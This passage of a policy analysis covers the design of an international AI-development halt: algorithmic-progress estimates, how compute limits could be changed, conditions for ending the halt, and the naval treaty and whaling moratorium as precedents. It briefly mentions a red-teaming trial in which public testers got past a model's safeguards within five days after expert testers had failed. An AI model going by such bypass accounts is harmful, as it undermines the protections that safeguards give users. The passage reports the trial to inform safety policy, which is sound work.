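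The true rate is uncertain, partly because researchers measure different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, including one by Amodei, all between about three- and fourfold. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds only 1.6-fold when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for much of the progress, and considers a tenfold annual rate possible. The highest estimate, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is sixtyfold.

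| Fall per year | Operations needed after five years | Time until the run fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 years |
| 2-fold | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 4.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 years |

The sixtyfold figure comes from finding the models that reached a given benchmark score with the least computing, and it depends on weights that the author chose subjectively. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version thought sixtyfold was too high and threefold too low. If the requirement fell sixtyfold a year for five years, sixteen chips could finish the run in about eight seconds. This implausible result is a good reason not to extrapolate that far.

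A halt would itself slow the fall in required computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, suggests that two innovations account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training runs get larger. If so, stopping the growth of training runs would remove much of the gain even without a ban on research. If the ceiling and the research ban together halved the pace, to a threefold fall every two years, the run would still need 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations after five years and would fit under the ceiling only after 8.4 years.

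Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement 7.2-fold by itself, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. AI systems that could do research would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, classifies algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Once researchers know a method, members cannot undo that through pressure, as they might with a state's refusal of inspections.

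### Changing the limits without reopening the treaty

To offset a threefold annual improvement in algorithms, members would have to lower the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²² operations after three years. The largest unregistered cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Lowering the limits can therefore offset better algorithms for only a few years unless the research ban works.

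Members need to be able to change the limits faster than their parliaments could ratify a new treaty. In an emergency, the MIRI draft lets its director-general change the ceiling, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days. The changes then lapse unless the Executive Council approves them, and either founder can block approval. Suppose somebody publishes a method as important as the transformer, and the director-general responds by lowering the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²³. If Washington withheld its approval, the ceiling would return to 10²⁴ after 30 days, when the method would already be widely known.

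Only the founders thus keep control of what they agreed to. Amendments take effect as soon as the Council agrees on them. Other parties may only recommend changes, which the Council need not adopt. Brazil, for example, could ratify one set of limits and later be bound by another. Its only remedy would be to withdraw, and it would then lose its large chip clusters. Under general treaty law, by contrast, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

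The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise. Its members can tighten the timetable for a chemical it already controls by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the change binds all members. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Domestic courts may still resist such arrangements. In 2006 an American appeals court declined to treat a later decision by the protocol's members as enforceable law, partly because Congress had not approved the decision.

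The drafters of an AI halt could similarly limit how far the technical body may tighten the rules on its own. They might let it lower the ceiling to 10²³ and the permitted cluster to eight chips, and require a wider vote for anything stricter. Before ratifying, a government could then tell its parliament the strictest limits the body could set alone. Leaving every change to the draft's three-yearly review conferences would be too slow, because the requirement could fall 27-fold between conferences at the threefold annual rate, or 216-fold at the sixfold rate. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

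### Conditions for ending the halt

Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. He calls a condition that would raise the ceiling a relaxation condition, and he judges each candidate by four criteria. Accuracy is how well it tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies are trying to satisfy it on paper. Verifiability is how clearly members can tell that someone has met it. He also asks how much sovereignty it leaves to each state and whether it has a successful precedent. He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. These are his grades:

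| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
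| Conditions specified later | – | – | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the only condition with high accuracy, but it is hard to define. Members could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the halt. But governments might disagree with the council or weigh unemployment against extinction differently, and they would be reluctant to let it decide for them.

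Technical milestones would leave less to opinion. Members might require a mathematical proof that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, or a complete explanation of how a model reaches its answers. Researchers are far from either, so members might prefer a practical test, though it would be less reliable. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and none found a way to obtain harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If members had made the first result a condition for relaxing the halt, they would have ended it too early.

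Other conditions are open to manipulation. A government that wanted the halt to continue could stage AI-related incidents, or refuse to join a global project that could not start without that government. Scher and colleagues suggest combining several conditions: a record of solving safety problems over years, expert agreement on methods for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious joint project. Requiring all four would be safer but slower. If each had an independent 70 percent chance of being met within ten years, the chance of meeting them all in that time would be about 24 percent.

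Nobody can yet write good conditions for relaxing the limits, so Finke recommends a first phase of five years with the limits already in force. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions, which would have to cover uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. He takes the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed its members to study the ozone layer and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. The drawback is that governments would join without knowing the conditions for relaxing the limits, and would then have to negotiate them against a deadline.

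### What an end date does to loyalty

A fixed term gives impatient members a reason to wait, but members have less to lose by cheating as the end approaches. Suppose the halt is worth 1 a year to a member, and cheating would bring a single gain of 3 but end the halt. With five years left, the member would lose 5 to gain 3, so it complies. With two years left, it would lose only 2, so it cheats. If everyone expects cheating to begin then, the halt effectively ends two years early, and members are tempted to cheat even sooner. Members could reduce this problem by deciding whether to renew well before the term ends.

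They could also prepare for the restart without breaking any rule by building data centres and stockpiling chips. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If capacity kept growing at that pace, the first run after a five-year halt could be about 3,000 times larger than the last one before it. Finke would instead have members raise the ceiling gradually. A cap on chip production would also help limit the jump.

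Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement of unlimited duration because safety research might take decades. An impatient member would have no expiry date to prepare for, but it could escape the halt only by persuading the others to end it or by leaving the agreement. Suppose the member values its present position at 0.75, and that value falls by 0.05 a year as the medicines and industries it hoped for fail to appear. With *C* at 2 and the risk of catastrophe still at 15 percent, it would want to leave after about four years.

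### The naval building holiday

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a halt with a fixed term. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to scrap many of those they had. Japan could keep three tons of capital ships for every five that the United States and Britain each kept. Japan had a strong financial reason to accept, because its navy was consuming nearly a third of the national budget. The Americans and British also promised not to strengthen their bases in the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong.

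In 1930 the five powers extended the building halt to the end of 1936, but by then many Japanese officers resented the treaty, which allowed Japan 60 percent of American strength instead of the 70 percent its naval staff had wanted. After Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted further limits on smaller warships that year, a nationalist shot him, and he died the following year. Opponents of the treaties gained control of the navy. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, the Americans and British refused, and in December Japan gave the notice that ended the treaty for everyone two years later.

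The other powers were ready for the end of the halt. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaty expired. Japan had started designing the *Yamato* in 1934 and began building it in November 1937. At about 64,000 tons, it was almost twice the treaty's limit. During the halt, the powers also competed in ships it did not cover, especially large cruisers. AI companies might similarly turn from training new models to getting more out of existing ones.

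Still, the halt lasted nearly fifteen years, and Finke considers the treaty relatively successful. The minimum term probably kept Japan in the treaty longer than its later governments would have chosen. An indefinite treaty might not have kept it in any longer, since Japan had already invaded Manchuria in 1931 and announced its exit from the League of Nations in 1933. The other navies also had time to respond, because the *Yamato* took four years to build, far longer than a large training run takes.

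### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which manages whale stocks under a 1946 treaty, voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catches at zero from the 1985–86 season. The halt had no end date, but the commission was to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider new catch limits by 1990 at the latest. Changing the rule takes three quarters of the votes, so just over a quarter can keep it in place indefinitely.

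The whaling treaty let members exempt themselves by objecting in time. Norway did so and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan also objected, but it withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Japan then continued hunting whales under permits for scientific research, which the treaty allowed. A similar exemption for a capable state would defeat the purpose of an AI halt.

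The International Whaling Commission's scientists devised a cautious way to calculate safe catches. The commission accepted it in 1994 but did not put it into use, because members still disagreed about inspections and other rules. Talks on those rules broke down in 2006. By then many governments opposed commercial whaling however plentiful the whales were. In September 2018 the members voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling. Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

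Japan's exit did little damage to the whaling moratorium. Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic and killed fewer whales a year than it had under its research permits, and no other member had to start whaling in response. The dispute over the moratorium's purpose is more worrying for AI. Scher and colleagues point out that governments might support a halt because they fear unemployment or concentrated power, even if they are not worried about losing control of AI. Their support would help at the start. But if researchers learned to control superintelligence, those governments could still vote to continue the halt, and a state that had joined only to prevent a loss of control would feel cheated. The founding text should therefore state which dangers must recede before members loosen the limits on AI development.

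### When members cannot agree

The naval treaty ended because one power wanted to leave, whereas the whaling moratorium continues unless three quarters of the votes go against it. Finke's proposal resembles the naval treaty because an extension requires agreement. The MIRI draft is closer to the moratorium because either founder can block a higher ceiling. Suppose the United States and China each independently have a 60 percent chance of wanting to restart development. The chance of a restart is then 36 percent if both must agree to restart, and 84 percent if both must agree to continue the halt.

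As a middle course, the drafters could let each disagreement triple the ceiling and postpone the decision for a year or two. The impatient government would get something for staying, and the cautious one would avoid a full restart. But this could work only a few times, because five disagreements in a row would raise the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations.
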